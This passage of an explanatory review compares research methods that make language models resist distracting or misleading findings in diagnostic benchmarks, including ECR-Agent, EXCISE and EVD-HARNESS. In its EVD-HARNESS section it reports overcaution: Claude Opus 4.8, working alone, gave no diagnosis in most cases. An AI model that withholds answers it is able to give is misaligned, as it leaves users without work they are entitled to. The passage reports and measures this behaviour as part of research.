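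ECR-Agent also learned from example cases, whereas the other models were given none. In its training stage, it worked through 853 cases that Chen and colleagues had made from DDXPlus, the source of MedEinst's own cases. GPT-5 corrected its mistakes, and ECR-Agent stored the successful reasoning along with a summary of the evidence for each disease. Many of MedEinst's control cases are near-ties between two plausible diagnoses, so practice on cases from the same source could teach a system which one the dataset tends to favour.

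The reasoning steps alone raised baseline accuracy from 40.3% to 55.5%, and adding this training raised it to 69.5%. The pair failure rate was 64.1% without the training and 65.2% with it. The training therefore made ECR-Agent better at control cases but not at the matching trap cases.

MedEinst tests whether ECR-Agent responds to a surprising finding, and ECR-Agent still fails to respond in most of the pairs where it matters. The penalty for missing findings could make this problem worse with real patients, who often lack some of the typical signs of their disease. Chen and colleagues did not test ECR-Agent with distractor sentences or false claims.

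*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that edits the case itself. Several copies of a model act as specialists, and each removes or alters a finding to measure how much the probability of a diagnosis changes. If removing the rhomboid crystals left the probability of gout unchanged, that would suggest to the other copies that the crystals had played no part. The system improved accuracy for all seven models on ordinary diagnostic cases, with the largest gains for weaker ones such as Llama 3.1 8B. The paper does not test the system on paired cases or misleading cues.

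### EXCISE: blocking one sentence inside the model

EXCISE, which Hong and colleagues developed alongside MEDQA-TD, changes how the model processes the case. In language models, each word draws information from earlier words through a mechanism called attention. Blocking attention to a sentence prevents later words from drawing on it, so the model answers much as if the sentence weren't there.

Language models compute attention in many parallel units called heads, and earlier research had linked some of them to distraction. Hong and colleagues first tried switching off the heads that seemed responsible, between 83 and 250 depending on the model. This raised the average accuracy of four models on MEDQA-TD from 40.8% to 58.8%.

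A follow-up test added sentences that hinted at the *right* option. Switching off the heads lowered accuracy on these questions from 78.5% to 32.9%. A model that ignored the hint would have scored about the same as on the original questions, so the models were avoiding whichever option the sentence suggested, right or wrong. Blocking attention to the sentence itself gave 64.4% accuracy with misleading hints and 65.0% with helpful ones, both close to the models' baseline.

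In practice, nobody marks the distractor sentence in advance, so EXCISE has to find it. It starts with the model's two highest-scoring options and calculates the gap between their scores, called the margin. It then blocks each sentence in turn and calculates the margin between the same two options again:

influence of a sentence = original margin − margin with the sentence blocked

Suppose the model gives teardrop cells a score of 5 and smudge cells a score of 3, a margin of 2. Blocking the sentence about the parrot changes the scores to 2 and 4, so the margin becomes −2 and the sentence's influence is 2 − (−2) = 4. If blocking each of the other sentences changes the margin by less than 4, the sentence about the parrot is the candidate for removal.

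The most influential sentence may well be the most important finding, however. When EXCISE always blocked it, accuracy on the original questions fell by 7.9 to 10.2 points. The method therefore also checks whether the sentence fits the case. The model reads the sentence alone and the rest of the case alone, and EXCISE measures how similar its internal representations of the two are. It does the same for every other sentence:

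discordance = (mean similarity of the other sentences − similarity of this sentence) / standard deviation of the others

EXCISE blocks the most influential sentence only if its discordance exceeds a threshold, which is 1 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. When a distractor sentence had turned a right answer into a wrong one, it was the most discordant sentence in the case 78–93% of the time. The distractor therefore usually stood out in the models' internal states even though it changed their answers.

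The table compares EXCISE with the rewriting method. Scores on MEDQA-TD are averages over its two types of distractor sentence.

| Model | MEDQA-TD, no remedy | MEDQA-TD, rewriting | MEDQA-TD, EXCISE | Original questions, no remedy | Original questions, rewriting | Original questions, EXCISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 36.5% | 56.4% | 63.4% | 63.6% | 61.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.7% | 55.7% | 57.4% | 61.7% | 61.1% | 59.6% |
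| Meerkat 8B (medical) | 37.7% | 45.8% | 59.2% | 63.0% | 63.9% | 61.5% |
| Phi-4 | 50.7% | 66.8% | 66.0% | 70.9% | 71.5% | 69.1% |

For the three 8B models, on which Hong and colleagues base their main results, EXCISE raised scores by 16.7 to 22.8 points but lowered scores on the original questions by 1.5 to 2.1 points. It also raised scores by 5.0 to 10.7 points on MedDistractQA and by 5.7 to 24.8 on BiasMedQA. With Phi-4, simply asking the model to rewrite the question worked slightly better and did not lower scores on the original questions. The advantage of EXCISE may therefore be largest for models too weak to edit a case well.

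EXCISE needs access to the model's internal workings, so a hospital that uses GPT or Claude through an ordinary interface can't apply it. It also needs answer options, and it increases the time per question from 0.04 seconds to about 0.8. Hong and colleagues state that it isn't meant for false medical claims, which a model has to check rather than ignore.

Of these remedies, EXCISE most clearly risks suppressing a true but surprising finding, because it looks for a sentence that strongly affects the answer and doesn't fit the rest of the question. It blocked a sentence in 19% to 30% of the original questions, which contain no planted distraction. For Llama 3.1 8B, this corrected 4.7% of the wrong answers and made 6.4% of the right ones wrong.

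Whether EXCISE blocks a useful sentence probably depends more on the sentence's subject than on its medical meaning. A sentence about rhomboid crystals resembles the other sentences about the joint, so EXCISE might well leave it alone even though it contradicts the usual diagnosis. EXCISE is more likely to block a useful detail about the patient's life. If a man with pneumonia has just bought a parrot, he may have psittacosis, an infection that birds can carry. EXCISE could block the sentence about his parrot for the same reason that it blocks the one about the aunt's parrot. Hong and colleagues have not tested EXCISE on paired cases or on questions where an unusual exposure decides the diagnosis.

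### Making the model wait

When findings arrive one at a time, a model can avoid some misleading cues by waiting for more evidence. Feng and colleagues measured how much this would help in MEDEVM. When a model had diagnosed too early, they replaced the diagnosis with a decision to wait. Once the evidence was sufficient, the model could either diagnose or keep waiting.

Accuracy on these cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 points across the nine models. Between a third and a half of the cases went from wrong to right, and far fewer went from right to wrong. A hospital couldn't use this method, because it requires knowing in advance when the evidence will be sufficient. But the result confirms that many early mistakes happened because the models answered too soon.

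Feng and colleagues then built EVD-HARNESS (evidence-verified diagnosis harness), which must judge the timing itself. Before any testing, a language model turns published case reports into a set of linked reference pages. Some pages compare two diseases that doctors confuse, listing the features they share and the finding that separates them. The team left out reports connected with MEDEVM and other benchmarks.

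Each time a new finding arrives, the system adds it to the patient's record and retrieves the relevant pages. The model then either waits or proposes a diagnosis. If it proposes one, a second call to the same model reviews the proposal. The reviewer has to explain which findings favour this diagnosis over its rivals, name any missing information that could change the choice, and quote the patient's record in support. The system submits the diagnosis only if the reviewer accepts it and a program confirms that the quotations match the record exactly.

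The table shows percentages of all cases for each model alone and then with EVD-HARNESS. Cases without a diagnosis count as wrong. The last column covers only the 318 cases with a strong misleading finding, and shows the share in which the model chose the disease suggested by that finding before later evidence could correct the mistake.

| Model | Accuracy | Diagnosed early | No diagnosis | Misled |
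|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9 → 75.6 | 50.2 → 14.9 | 2.7 → 2.4 | 54.4 → 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.9 → 68.4 | 22.3 → 17.8 | 39.3 → 1.3 | 66.4 → 15.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9 → 62.9 | 36.0 → 14.4 | 16.4 → 6.0 | 33.0 → 6.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.2 → 78.0 | 49.6 → 20.4 | 5.3 → 2.9 | 49.1 → 13.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2 → 85.3 | 11.3 → 10.9 | 59.8 → 8.4 | 27.4 → 6.9 |

Claude's gain of 51 points is the largest, but it has little to do with misleading cues. EVD-HARNESS mainly got an overcautious model to give a diagnosis more often. Alone, Claude gave no diagnosis in most cases, and it was right about 85% of the time when it did give one. With EVD-HARNESS, it gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases and was right in 93% of those.

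The figures for misled answers count only wrong diagnoses made before the correcting evidence appears, so a system that always waited for that evidence would have none. EVD-HARNESS also left fewer cases without a diagnosis, so it did not get its results by always waiting. But some of the improvement probably comes from waiting longer rather than from judging the misleading finding better.

On a sample of 200 cases, removing the reference pages lowered accuracy by 9.0 to 14.5 points, and removing the reviewer lowered it by 3.5 to 9.0. Random pages were only about a point better than no pages, so the content of the pages matters. With both parts removed, Claude still scored 75.0%, so most of its gain must come from the rest of the system. One possible reason is that the system shows the model only its last two decisions, which may keep it from waiting just because it had waited before. The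 other four models did no better using the system without these parts than they had alone.

EVD-HARNESS doesn't seem to suppress surprising findings that arrive in time. In MEDEVM, the finding that makes the diagnosis certain typically comes late, after many others that also fit rival diseases, and EVD-HARNESS diagnosed more of these cases correctly. But a true finding that arrives after the system has submitted its diagnosis can't change it. Feng and colleagues also haven't tested replacing the deciding finding so that a different diagnosis becomes correct. The model that makes a proposal also reviews it, so it could repeat its mistake and support it with accurate quotations.
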